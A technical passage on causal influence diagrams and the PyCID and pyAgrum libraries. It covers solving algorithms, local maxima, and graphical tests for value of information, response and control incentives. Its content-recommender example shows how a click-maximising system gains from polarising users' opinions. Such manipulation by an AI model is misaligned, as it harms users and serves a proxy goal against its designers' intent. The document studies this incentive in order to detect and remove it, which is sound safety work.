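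Coarse values cause a different kind of error. All the tables in PyCID are finite, and pyAgrum handles a continuous quantity by cutting it into intervals, such as 1 to 3 and 3 to 6. The agent then cannot distinguish values within an interval. For example, a machine's wear might be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and the machine should stop if the wear exceeds 3. The agent reads a wear sensor and earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. With four intervals of equal width, the best policy earns 1. With two, the agent cannot tell wear of 2.5 from wear of 3.5, and the best policy earns only 0.75 on average. The two-interval model would therefore understate the sensor's value by 0.25 without any warning.

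A missing option has the same effect on a decision. If an agent must guess *S* without seeing it and loses the square of its error, it loses 2 on average when it can guess only −1 or 1, but 1 when it can also guess 0. A modeller can check for both problems by doubling the number of values and solving again, repeating until neither the policy nor the expected utility changes much.

In games, the most damaging mistake is to give a payoff to the wrong agent. Fox and colleagues enter the Prisoner's Dilemma with each prisoner's payoff equal to minus their years in prison. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner gets 0 and the other gets −3. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. If the user swaps `U1` and `U2` in the dictionary of payoffs, each prisoner tries to shorten the other's sentence, and both cooperate. The code also swaps the rows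 and columns of the first player's payoff table to get the second player's payoffs. If the user forgets this step, both prisoners share the first one's payoff, and the equilibrium is for the first to defect and the second to cooperate.

One query exposes both errors:

`macid.expected_utility(context={'D1': 'd', 'D2': 'c'}, agent=2)`

This is the second prisoner's payoff when only the first defects. It should be −3, but both faulty models give 0. Testing only outcomes where the prisoners choose alike would find nothing wrong, because their payoffs are then equal. In a game with few outcomes, it is simplest to test every outcome for every agent.

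Similar spot checks work for a model with one agent. pyAgrum's tutorial includes the oil wildcatter, a standard textbook problem about whether to test a site and whether to drill. Fixing the hidden state of the site gives a best payoff of 0 if it is dry, 50 if wet and 200 if soaking. Anyone who knows the problem can confirm these figures by hand, since nobody who knew the state would pay for a test or drill a dry well. PyCID can also draw random cases from a model with the `sample()` method, which Ecosyste.ms lists among the library's additions. A few dozen cases are often enough to show a combination of values that could never occur in reality.

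### Generating random diagrams

PyCID can also build diagrams at random, with `random_cid` for one agent and `random_macid` for several. The user sets the number of nodes, decisions and utility nodes, and for a game the last two are separate for each agent. The other settings are:

- `edge_density`, the number of arrows as a share of the maximum possible, which is $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ nodes, so that a density of 0.4 with ten nodes means 18 arrows;
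- `max_in_degree`, the largest number of arrows that may enter one node;
- `add_cpds`, which attaches random probabilities and payoffs if it is true and leaves a bare graph if it is false;
- `sufficient_recall`, which requires that each agent's decisions can be put in an order where no decision depends on the rule of a later one;
- `max_resampling_attempts`, the number of graphs to try before giving up.

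The last setting exists because PyCID uses rejection sampling. It draws random graphs until one meets all the requirements or the attempts run out. Strict requirements can use up all the attempts, and the user then has to allow more or relax a requirement, for example by raising the limit on incoming arrows.

Random diagrams are most useful for testing a general claim before trying to prove it. A user can write a short function that checks the claim on one diagram, run it on a few thousand random graphs and stop at the first failure. For example, this would soon disprove the claim that an observation is always worth having if it affects the payoff by a route other than the decision. That claim fails when *X* affects *Y*, only *Y* affects the payoff directly, and the agent sees both, because *X* adds nothing once the agent knows *Y*. A counterexample from the generator will usually be larger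 than this one, but the user can make it small enough to follow by deleting nodes one at a time while the claim still fails.

A claim that holds in a few thousand random graphs may still be false. Random probabilities almost never produce an exact tie or two effects that cancel perfectly, so a random search will usually miss a counterexample that depends on either. Averages over random graphs also depend on the chosen density and limits, and these graphs may look quite different from the diagrams people draw of real problems.

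Solver developers use random diagrams to compare speed. *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* (Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon, 2012) tested a new algorithm on random problems with up to 150 variables and $10^{64}$ possible solutions, and the algorithm outperformed a leading one of the time. pyAgrum has its own generator for influence diagrams, which is more convenient for testing code that uses pyAgrum's solver.

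## Finding the optimal policy of a single decision maker

Once a model's probabilities and utilities are specified, a program can search for the policy with the highest expected utility. If the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, several exact methods find that policy by working backwards from the last decision. If the agent forgets some of this, working backwards can fail, and some programs then return a suboptimal policy without warning.

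A noisier version of the grade predictor works as a test case. Half the applicants are strong. A strong applicant sends a strong application with probability 0.9, and a weak applicant does so with probability 0.3. The predictor sees only the application and scores 1 if it predicts the applicant's quality correctly and 0 otherwise. Arrows run from quality to application, from application to prediction, and from both quality and prediction to accuracy.

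### Trying every policy

The predictor has two possible observations and two options after each, so it has $2^2 = 4$ deterministic policies. Copying the application scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. Inverting it scores 0.2, and making the same prediction every time scores 0.5. A program that evaluates all four and keeps the best is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. It can ignore policies that randomise, because their expected utility is an average over deterministic policies and so can't exceed that of the best one.

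A decision can have too many policies to list. Mauá and colleagues give the example of a decision with ten options and four observed variables, each with three values. There are $3^4 = 81$ possible observations and therefore $10^{81}$ decision rules. With only one decision, however, a program doesn't need to list the rules. The agent's choice after one observation doesn't affect its expected utility after another, so the program can pick the best option for each observation separately. This requires computing 81 × 10 = 810 expected utilities.

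With several decisions, the best option at one may depend on the rules used at the others, so the shortcut no longer works by itself. An agent with perfect memory can avoid this problem by starting with its last decision. When it makes that decision, it knows everything it did before, so its earlier rules don't affect which option is best.

### Removing nodes from the diagram

Nilsson and Lauritzen (2000), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, trace the first direct methods to Olmsted in 1983 and Shachter in 1986. Shachter's algorithm, from *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, removes one node at a time, keeping the best achievable expected utility the same, until only the utility node is left. It uses four operations:

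- **Deleting a dead end.** If a chance or decision node has no outgoing arrows, nothing depends on it and it can go.
- **Averaging out a chance node.** If a chance node's only arrow leads to the utility node, the program replaces the payoffs with their averages over the chance node's values. The utility node inherits the chance node's parents.
- **Maximising out a decision.** If a decision's only arrow leads to the utility node, and the agent observes all the utility node's other parents, the program records the best option for each observation and keeps the payoff that it earns.
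- **Reversing an arrow.** The program can turn round an arrow between two chance nodes by applying Bayes' rule, provided no other directed path connects them. Each node inherits the other's parents.

In the example, the program cannot average out quality at the start, because quality has arrows to both the application and accuracy. It therefore uses Bayes' rule to reverse the arrow between quality and application. This gives that 60% of applications are strong, and that 75% of the strong applications and 12.5% of the weak ones come from strong applicants.

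Quality now leads only to accuracy, so the program averages over quality. After a strong application, the expected accuracy is 0.75 for predicting 1 and 0.25 for predicting 0. After a weak one, it is 0.125 for predicting 1 and 0.875 for predicting 0. The program then chooses the better prediction in each case, which is 1 after a strong application and 0 after a weak one. Finally, it averages over applications to get an expected accuracy of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.8.

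### Alternating sums and maxima

Variable elimination does the same calculation on the tables, without redrawing the graph. It removes a chance variable by summing over its values and a decision by taking a maximum. With $q$ for quality, $a$ for the application, $p$ for the prediction and $u$ for accuracy, the best expected utility is

$$\sum_a \max_p \sum_q \Pr(q)\,\Pr(a \mid q)\,u(p, q).$$

The program computes the inner sum first. For a strong application, this sum is 0.45 if the prediction is 1 and 0.15 if it is 0. For a weak application, it is 0.05 if the prediction is 1 and 0.35 if it is 0. The program then takes the larger value for each type of application, 0.45 and 0.35, and adds them to get 0.8.

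The order of the operations matters. If the program took the maximum before summing over $q$, it would choose a separate prediction for each true quality. The result would be 1, which is the score of a predictor that can see the truth. A program must therefore sum over everything the agent has not seen before it maximises. For $n$ decisions the pattern is

$$\sum_{I_0} \max_{D_1} \sum_{I_1} \max_{D_2} \cdots \max_{D_n} \sum_{I_n},$$

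where $I_0$ contains what the agent sees before its first decision, $I_1$ what it sees between the first and the second, and $I_n$ what it never sees.

This pattern depends on perfect memory and on the decisions having one fixed order, which Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2012) call regularity in *The Complexity of Approximately Solving Influence Diagrams*. With perfect memory, the last decision rule needs an entry for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

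Many programs organise the sums and maxima with a junction tree. They group variables that occur in the same tables into overlapping clusters and link the clusters into a tree. They then pass a table along each link, summarising everything on the far side of that link, so they never have to build one table over all the variables. According to Nilsson and Lauritzen, Jensen and colleagues adapted this method to influence diagrams in 1994 with "strong" junction trees, whose structure is consistent with the order of the sums and maxima.

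Cooper's 1988 method uses an ordinary Bayesian network program to find the best option. It rescales the payoffs so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and treats each rescaled payoff as the probability that an added yes-or-no variable is "yes". The best option is the one that makes "yes" most probable. In Cooper's example, the first action has a payoff of 4 if an event happens and −1 if it does not, while the second has a payoff of −3 if the event happens and 7 if it does not. The rescaled payoffs are 0.7 and 0.2 for the first action and 0 and 1 for the second. If the event has probability $p$ whichever action the agent takes, "yes" has probability $0.2 + 0.5p$ under the first action and $1 - p$ under the second. The first action is better when $p$ is above 8/15, and the original payoffs give the same threshold.

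### Updating one rule at a time

An agent that forgets has fewer policies to choose from, but its best policy can be harder to find, because the alternating pattern no longer applies. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, introduced limited-memory influence diagrams together with a method called single policy updating. (Their "policy" is a decision rule in the terms used here.) It works as follows:

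1. Give every decision a starting rule, usually one that picks all options with equal probability.
2. Take one decision and remove its rule, leaving the others in place.
3. For each observation and each option at that decision, add up probability times utility over all the other variables.
4. For each observation, make the option with the highest total the new rule.
5. Go on to the next decision, and stop when a full round leaves the expected utility unchanged.

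No update can lower the expected utility, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the method always stops. It stops at a local maximum, meaning a policy that no change to a single decision rule can improve.

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's example, a pig breeder sells a pig after four months, for 1000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may treat it for 100 kroner. The test detects 80% of sick pigs and clears 90% of healthy ones. The breeder keeps no records, so each treatment decision depends only on that month's test result.

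Treating at random earns 644 kroner on average. The method updates the last decision first. The best rule for that decision is to treat if the test is positive, which raises the average to 667 kroner. The same rule is best in the second month and raises the average to 690. In the first month, the best rule is never to treat, which raises it to 727. A second round of updates leaves all the rules unchanged.

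This example is small enough that Lauritzen and Nilsson could try every policy, and they found that 727 kroner is the true maximum for a breeder without records. With full records the best policy earns 729, so the records are worth only 2 kroner per pig. That policy is considerably more complicated. For example, the breeder treats in the third month if that month's test is positive or if both earlier tests were positive.

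The method also scales better with the number of months, because the largest cluster of the junction tree stays the same size when no records are kept. With full records, one cluster has to contain every test and treatment, so it grows with each extra month.

### How single policy updating gets stuck

A local maximum can be well below the best achievable result. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, each with the options 0 and 1, and cannot see or remember one when making the other. Both affect a single payoff:

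| | Second decision 0 | Second decision 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First decision 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First decision 1 | −2 | 3 |

The best policy is to choose 1 both times, for a payoff of 3. Single policy updating starts with both decisions random, which earns 0.75 on average. If it updates the first decision first, option 0 earns (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and option 1 earns (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5, so it picks 0. At the second decision, option 0 earns 2 and option 1 earns 0, so it picks 0 again. The method stops there, with a payoff of 2, because reaching 3 requires changing both decisions at once. Changing only the first would lower the payoff to −2, and changing only the second would lower it to 0.

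The outcome depends on the order in which the method updates the decisions. If it updates the second decision first, option 1 has an average payoff of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and option 0 has an average payoff of (2 − 2)/2 = 0. The method therefore chooses 1 for the second decision and then 1 for the first, which gives a payoff of 3.

The result also depends on the starting rule. With the first decision updated first, the method reaches 3 whenever the second decision starts with a probability above 4/7 of choosing 1. If a user draws that probability at random between 0 and 1, a single run has about a 43% chance of succeeding, and the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about 0.4%. Restarting from random rules is therefore a useful precaution that takes little computation, though larger problems can have many more local maxima.

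*Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Nilsson and Höhle, 2005) examined the quality of these local maxima and proposed three alternative methods. One of them, greedy search, always updates the decision that gives the largest improvement. In the example above, updating the first decision would raise the average from 0.75 to 1, and updating the second would raise it to 1.5, so greedy search starts with the second and reaches 3.

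Greedy search fails, however, on a problem from Mauá and colleagues. A fire station has three units, and sending a unit costs 1. If all three go, they put out the fire and earn 3.5; otherwise they earn nothing. Sending all three is best, with a net payoff of 0.5. But when the other two units go or stay at random, sending the third adds only 3.5/4 = 0.875 on average, less than its cost. Each update therefore keeps another unit at the station, and the search ends with a payoff of 0, whatever order it updates the units in.

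Mauá and colleagues also measured how often single policy updating falls short of the optimum, using random diagrams in which a chain of chance events runs alongside a series of decisions. With ten decisions and twenty values per variable, it missed the optimum by at least 10% in a quarter of the diagrams and by about 70% in the worst one. Good average performance therefore doesn't guarantee a near-optimal policy for a particular model.

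### When the local maximum is the true maximum

Lauritzen and Nilsson give a graphical test that guarantees the optimum. It identifies a decision whose best rule is the same whatever the agent does at the other decisions. A decision passes if the payoffs it can affect are d-separated from all the other decisions and their observations, given the decision itself and what the agent observes when making it.

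The program finds the best rule for such a decision while all the other decisions are random. It then treats the decision as a chance node with that rule as its probability table and looks for another decision that qualifies. If it can process every decision this way, the diagram is *soluble*, and one round of updates in this order finds the true optimum.

Any diagram with a single decision is soluble, as is any with a fixed order of decisions and perfect memory. The two-decision example is not soluble because both decisions have arrows into the payoff and the agent makes each without seeing the other. Adding an arrow from the first decision to the second would make it soluble. The second decision would then have its own best rule, copying the first, and the agent would choose 1 for the first. Some diagrams that fail the solubility test pass it once useless observations are removed.

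Even when a diagram fails the solubility test, the test can help bound how far a local maximum could be below the optimum. Lauritzen and Nilsson modified the pig breeder's diagram so that each month the breeder also knows the previous month's test result and treatment, and whether the pig was actually healthy then. No real breeder would know the pig's true health, but the modified diagram is soluble and its optimum is 732 kroner. Extra information cannot reduce the best result, so we know without trying every policy that the breeder without records can earn at most 732 kroner, and that the policy worth 727 is within 5 kroner of the best.

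### Exact methods for agents that forget

Mauá and colleagues avoid local maxima by keeping several partial policies at once, each of which fixes the rules at only some decisions. The program drops a partial policy only if another does at least as well for every value of the variables it has yet to process.

For the fire station, the table gives the payoff after the program has considered the first two units, before subtracting any cost of the third:

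| First two units | Third unit goes | Third unit stays |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | 1.5 | −2 |
| Only one goes | −1 | −1 |
| Both stay | 0 | 0 |

Sending only one of the two units is worse than sending neither, whatever the third unit does, so the program drops those two options. It keeps "both go", which is better if the third unit goes, and "both stay", which is better if the third unit stays. Adding the third unit then gives four complete policies to compare instead of eight. The best is to send all three, which gives 0.5. In the two-decision example, neither choice at the first decision beats the other in both columns, so the program keeps both and finds the payoff of 3.

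The full method first adds a constant to the payoffs so that none is negative. It also compares probabilities, and it replaces a decision that has observations with a set of decisions that have none, one for each possible observation. The result is always exact, but in the worst case the program has to keep every policy until the end.

Mixed-integer programming turns the choice of a policy into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no unknowns. Let $x$ be 1 if the agent chooses 1 at the first decision and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be the same for the second. The payoff in the two-decision example is then $7xy - 4x - 2y + 2$. Standard solvers need a linear formula, so the program replaces the product $xy$ with a new unknown $w$ and solves

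$$\max\; 7w - 4x - 2y + 2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \le x,\; w \le y,\; x, y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The answer is $x = y = w = 1$, for a payoff of 3. On larger problems, the solver first lets $x$ and $y$ be fractions. This version is much easier to solve and gives an upper limit on the payoff. The solver then fixes the unknowns to 0 or 1 a few at a time and discards any branch whose upper limit is below the best policy found so far. A user who stops the solver early therefore knows how far from optimal its policy could be; single policy updating does not provide this bound. DecisionProgramming.jl uses this approach. Mauá and colleagues compare their method with an earlier mixed-integer translation by de Campos and Ji (2008), which solved small problems exactly.

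### Which program uses which method

pyAgrum's solver, `ShaferShenoyLIMIDInference`, passes tables through a junction tree and accepts only soluble diagrams. This is why it rejected the tutorial's diagram with two decisions until the user added the no-forgetting assumption, and it should reject the two-decision example above for the same reason. The method `isSolvable()` checks this in advance. The no-forgetting assumption is as harmless in the two-decision example as it was in the tutorial, and adding it gives the correct payoff of 3.

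Hugin uses single policy updating, which starts from the "initial policy" in each decision node. Madsen and Kjærulff (2007) used Hugin to represent and solve limited-memory diagrams for the diagnosis and control of autonomous vehicles. Anyone solving such diagrams in Hugin should solve them again with different initial policies to see whether the expected utility improves.

GeNIe's policy evaluation method follows Cooper and gives the expected utility of every option in every situation. Its other method is faster but gives only the best option at the first decision.

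Fox and colleagues do not name the algorithm behind PyCID's `solve`, but the two-decision example is a quick test of whether it can get stuck:

```python
payoff = {(0, 0): 2, (0, 1): 0, (1, 0): -2, (1, 1): 3}
cid = pycid.CID(
    [('D1', 'U'), ('D2', 'U')],
    decisions=['D1', 'D2'],
    utilities=['U'],
)
cid.add_cpds(D1=[0, 1], D2=[0, 1],
             U=lambda D1, D2: payoff[D1, D2])
cid.add_cpds(*cid.solve().values())
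cid.expected_utility({})
```

A solver that returns 2 has stopped at a local maximum. A result of 3 could be luck, so it is worth repeating the test with the payoffs 0 and −2 swapped. A solver that starts from random decision rules and updates one decision at a time in a fixed order will return 2 in one of the two versions.

### Several optimal policies

Often more than one policy is optimal. If the predictor's application form contained no information about quality, all four of its policies would score 0.5. PyCID's `solve` returns a single rule for each decision, without indicating whether others are equally good. A program's choice among optimal policies can depend on the order in which the user listed the options, or on a rounding error. The returned policy is therefore weak evidence of how an agent trained on the same objective would behave. The agent might learn a different optimal policy,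 which can have very different effects on anything the utility node leaves out.

A user can check for a tie by forcing each option in turn and comparing the expected utilities. For the example in which *U* is *S* times *D*, with the optimal rule already in place, the call is

`cid.expected_utility(context={'S': 1}, intervention={'D': -1})`

The result is −1, compared with 1 for *D* = 1, so there is no tie after this observation. If the results were equal, the agent could choose either value of *D*, given its rules at any other decisions.

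With several decisions, combining rules from different optimal policies may give a policy that is not optimal. Suppose a decision maker chooses 0 or 1 at each of two decisions, without observing either choice when making the other, and earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. "Always 0" at both is optimal, and so is "always 1" at both, but taking one rule from each policy earns 0. Choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability at both decisions earns 0.5 on average, and changing only one rule cannot improve on that. Single policy updating would therefore never leave its random starting rules if it kept them whenever they tied for best. For this reason, Lauritzen and Nilsson's guarantee that it ends at a local maximum requires every update to pick a deterministic rule.

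### Choices after impossible observations

*Strategy Graphs for Influence Diagrams* (Hansen, Shi and Kastrantas, 2022) describes the traditional output of a solver as a sequence of rules, one per decision, that assign an action to each relevant history. Some of these histories may have probability zero. For example, if a sensor's list of values includes "fault" but its table gives faults no probability, the rule still has a line for "fault". Every action on that line adds 0 to the expected utility, so the actions tie and the program prints an arbitrary one. If faults can actually occur, the user has to give them a positive probability and solve again.

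The agent's earlier choices can also make an otherwise possible observation impossible, and a solver can then stop at a suboptimal policy even when the agent has perfect memory. This can happen in the two-decision example if we add an arrow from the first decision to the second and start single policy updating with the rule "always 0" at the first. When the method updates the second decision, the first is never 1, so the action it assigns to that case is arbitrary. If that action is 0, switching the first decision to 1 would earn −2, so the method keeps its current policy, which earns 2, although the diagram is soluble and the optimum is 3.

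Starting from random rules avoids this, because every choice then has a nonzero probability and the optimized rule for the second decision copies the first. Lauritzen and Nilsson therefore require such a start for their guarantee, and they point out that an earlier theorem by Zhang, Qi and Poole was inaccurate because it overlooked the problem.

The same gap matters when a solved model is used to predict what happens if an outsider interferes. In the version with the arrow, two policies achieve the maximum of 3. Both choose 1 at the first decision and 1 after seeing a 1, but after seeing a 0, one chooses 0 and the other chooses 1. If someone forces the first decision to 0, the policy that responds with 0 gets 2 and the one that responds with 1 gets 0. An optimal policy reliably predicts the agent's response only if the solver computed that response while the forced choice still had a positive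 probability.

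## Detecting incentives from the graph and measuring them

Incentive tests need only the graph, whereas an optimal policy depends on a particular set of probabilities and payoffs. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give tests for value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. They prove that each test rules out a property whenever no choice of probabilities and payoffs could produce it, which is the most a test on the graph alone can do. The proofs cover a single agent with a single decision.

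### Removing useless observations first

The main example is an extended version of the grade predictor. The predictor now sees an applicant's gender and high school, and the university doesn't want it to treat applicants differently by gender or race. Race affects which school an applicant attended, school affects education, and education affects the applicant's grade at university. Gender affects none of these. Fox and colleagues enter the diagram as follows, with `Gr` for the true grade and `P` for the predicted one:

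```python
cid = pycid.CID(
    [('R', 'HS'), ('HS', 'E'), ('E', 'Gr'), ('Gr', 'Ac'),
     ('HS', 'P'), ('Ge', 'P'), ('P', 'Ac')],
    decisions=['P'],
    utilities=['Ac'],
)
```

An observation $X$ is requisite if it is d-connected to a utility node that the decision can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. School is requisite because the intermediate nodes on the path school → education → grade → accuracy are unknown. Gender is not requisite, for the same reason as the typeface in the smaller example. The known prediction blocks one of its paths to accuracy, and the known school blocks the other.

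Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations gives the requisite graph, which some papers call the minimal reduction or d-reduction. In this example, it is the original graph without the arrow from gender to prediction. The tests for response incentives and value of control use the requisite graph. In the original graph, gender has a directed path to both the prediction and accuracy, so both tests would wrongly flag it.

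### Value of information

The value of information of $X$ for a decision $D$ is the difference between two optimal results, one with an information link from $X$ to $D$ and one without it:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}) - \max_\pi \mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}).$$

The value of information, which *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) also calls the "value of clairvoyance", is defined only for variables that the decision does not affect. According to the paper, the difference in expected monetary value with and without the information only approximates what the information is worth. The two amounts can differ for a risk-averse buyer, whose willingness to pay depends on how much is at stake.

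To run the graphical test, the program adds the arrow from $X$ to $D$ if it is missing and checks whether $X$ is then requisite. PyCID's `admits_voi(cid, 'P', 'E')` tests one variable, and `admits_voi_list(cid, 'P')` returns all the variables that pass. For the grade predictor, the list contains school, education and the true grade. Education and the true grade qualify even though the predictor observes neither, because each has an open path to accuracy when the school is known. Race does not qualify because its only path to the grade goes through the school.

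Value of information therefore covers things the agent may be unable to find out. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object that by this measure, a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even if the sensors are broken beyond repair. They wanted a concept limited to what the agent can act on.

### Response incentives

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy makes the decision respond causally to it. Carey and colleagues define this to mean that, for each optimal policy, some intervention on the variable would change the decision under some outcome of the model's random factors. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the agent cannot plan for it.

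A variable admits a response incentive if the requisite graph has a directed path from it to the decision. PyCID checks this with `admits_ri` and `admits_ri_list`, which take the same arguments as before. School and race both admit response incentives, because school has an arrow into the prediction and race has a path to it through school. Education and the true grade do not, because they have no path to the prediction, and neither does gender, because its arrow has been removed.

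Race thus has a response incentive but no value of information. Adding an applicant's race as an input would not improve the predictor when it already has the school as an input, but using the school makes its predictions depend on race. "Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) proposes a standard under which changing an applicant's race should not change the decision. If race has a response incentive, every optimal policy violates this standard.

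The proposed remedy is to hide the school from the predictor:

`cid.remove_edge('HS', 'P')`

Fox and colleagues report that no variable has a response incentive after the redesign hides the school from the predictor. However, race now passes the value-of-information test. With the school hidden, nothing blocks the path from race to the grade, so the predictor would gain from learning an applicant's race. The redesign therefore works only if the predictor's inputs exclude race and anything else in the form that reveals it.

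### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

The other example is a content recommender that chooses posts (*P*) to maximise clicks (*C*). It bases its choice on a model (*M*) of the user's original opinions (*O*), which it cannot see directly. The posts can change those opinions, and the influenced opinions (*I*) affect the clicks. The arrows are *O* → *M*, *O* → *I*, *M* → *P*, *P* → *I*, *I* → *C* and *P* → *C*. The designers want posts that suit each user but worry that the system will use polarising posts to make users easier to predict.

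The value of control of a variable $X$ is the most the agent could gain if it could also choose how $X$ behaves:

$$\max_{\pi,\, g} \mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{M}_{g}) - \max_\pi \mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{M}).$$

Here $g$ replaces the probability table of $X$ with any other table that has the same parents. The graphical test is whether the requisite graph has a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. `admits_voc_list(cid)` returns *O*, *M*, *I* and *C* for the recommender. *M* is in the list because a better model would lead to better-chosen posts. Improving the model is a different kind of control from changing what users think.

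As with the broken altimeter, the concept includes things that the agent cannot do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, though it may have no way to bring that about. An instrumental control incentive requires that the decision can influence the variable and that the influence affects utility. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility if $X$ takes the value it would have had under another option $d$, while everything else follows the option actually chosen. The variable has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, there is an observation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an option $d$ for which

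$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D].$$

*Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains this by splitting the decision into two copies, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts through everything else. The incentive is present if the first copy still affects utility.

$X$ passes the test if it lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node, endpoints included. `admits_ici_list(cid, 'P')` returns *I*, *P* and *C*. Users can ignore *P*, the decision itself, because it lies on the path trivially. The important entry is *I*, which confirms the designers' worry that the agent could benefit from influencing opinions.

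In the redesign, the recommender is rewarded for predicted clicks (*PC*) instead of actual ones. The prediction comes from the separately trained model of the user's preferences, so the arrows into *PC* run from *M* and *P*. No arrow now leaves *I*, and PyCID no longer finds an incentive to control it. But the arrow from posts to opinions remains, so users' opinions may still shift as a side effect. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), introduces a separate concept for this, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not the agent gains by it.

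The redesign also assumes that the posts do not affect the model *M*. If the developers retrain the model on later behaviour, there is a path from today's posts, through changed opinions, to tomorrow's model and predicted clicks. A diagram covering both days would admit the incentive again if the system were rewarded over both.

The table lists what each test gives on the four diagrams, following PyCID's conventions.

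| | `admits_voi_list` | `admits_ri_list` | `admits_voc_list` | `admits_ici_list` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade predictor | HS, E, Gr | R, HS | R, HS, E, Gr, Ac | P, Ac |
| School hidden | R, HS, E, Gr | None | R, HS, E, Gr, Ac | P, Ac |
| Content recommender | O, M | O, M | O, M, I, C | P, I, C |
| Rewarded for predicted clicks | M | O, M | O, M, PC | P, PC |

The response incentives on *O* and *M* are desirable, since the designers want posts to suit the user. The tests identify incentives, but whether an incentive is a problem depends on the variable. To see the results on the graph, a user can pass any single-variable test to `cid.draw_property`, which colours the variables that satisfy it. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which develops PyCID, also maintains cid-latex, a LaTeX package for drawing diagrams and labelling incentives in papers.

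### Putting numbers on information and control

Measuring these values requires probabilities for the grade predictor example. Let race, school, education and grade each be 0 or 1. Race is uniform, and each of the others equals the one before it with probability 0.9, so school is also uniform. A correct prediction earns 1 point.

```python
def copy(x):
    return pycid.noisy_copy(x, probability=0.9, domain=[0, 1])

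cid.add_cpds(
    R=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    Ge=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    HS=lambda R: copy(R),
    E=lambda HS: copy(HS),
    Gr=lambda E: copy(E),
    P=[0, 1],
    Ac=lambda Gr, P: int(Gr == P),
)
pycid.quantitative_voi(cid, 'P', 'HS')
```

This calculation uses the original diagram, which includes the arrow from school to prediction. The 2021 paper misspells the function's name as `quantitatative_voi`. The result should be 0.32, the difference between the scores of a predictor given the school and one given only gender. The grade matches the school if both copies succeed or both fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the first predictor scores 0.82. The second scores 0.5.

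A predictor that also saw the applicant's education would score 0.9, so education adds 0.08. Seeing the true grade would give a perfect score, adding 0.18. These values depend on what the predictor already sees. If the school is hidden, education adds 0.4 and the true grade adds 0.5. The value of seeing race rises from 0 to 0.256, because the grade matches race with probability 0.756. Hiding the school therefore lowers the university's accuracy by 0.32 and gives it an incentive to use race in its predictions.

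To compute the value of control, a user can try each replacement for a variable's table, solve again and keep the best result. If education were always 1, the grade would be 1 with probability 0.9, and predicting 1 every time would score 0.9. No other replacement does better, so controlling education raises the score by 0.08. Controlling the grade raises it by 0.18, since a predictor that could fix everyone's grade would always be right. Controlling the school does not raise the score, although the graph's structure allows for a positive value. The predictor already sees the school, and grades are equally predictable at both schools.

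That zero depends on the symmetry of the example. If education copied the school perfectly at school 1 and with probability 0.9 at school 0, the predictor would score 0.9 on applicants from school 1 and 0.82 on the rest, averaging 0.86. Sending everyone to school 1 would raise that average by 0.04. The number of possible replacements grows quickly with the size of the variable. Turning the variable into a second decision avoids listing them, but the best rule for that decision and the best rule for the prediction can then depend on each other, and a solver may stop at a local maximum.

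Response incentives are harder to measure because the probability tables do not contain enough information. Suppose we want to know what share of predictions would change if every applicant's race were switched. The table for school specifies only that school matches race with probability 0.9. In one model that fits this table, a random 10% of applicants go to the opposite school from the one their race points to, so switching race changes the school, and hence the prediction, for everyone. In another model with identical tables, 80% of applicants follow their race and the remaining 20% draw a school at random regardless of race, so switching race changes only 80% of predictions. Telling the two apart requires a structural model, which PyCID does not support.

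### When an admitted incentive vanishes

A positive test means only that some choice of numbers produces the incentive. Suppose that 95% of applicants from one school and 60% of those from the other get a high grade. The school is informative about the grade, and the graph admits value of information for the school. But the best prediction is "high" for both schools, so a predictor scores 0.775 whether or not it sees the school, and the value of information is 0. There are also no response incentives on school or race, because the only optimal policy gives everyone the same prediction.

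With two equally common schools, knowing an applicant's school has no value whenever more than half of the applicants from each school get high grades, or fewer than half from each do. If the two rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, this would happen half the time. Two d-connected variables are usually dependent, because independence would require an exact coincidence in the numbers. We can be much less confident that an incentive the graph admits is actually present, because information has value only if it changes the best choice.

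A single number can make a large difference in the content recommender example. Half the users are moderate and half are extreme, and the model of their opinions is accurate. A moderate post changes nobody's opinion, while a polarising post makes a moderate user extreme with probability 0.8. Extreme users click on every polarising post and no moderate ones. Moderate users click on half of the moderate posts and no polarising ones.

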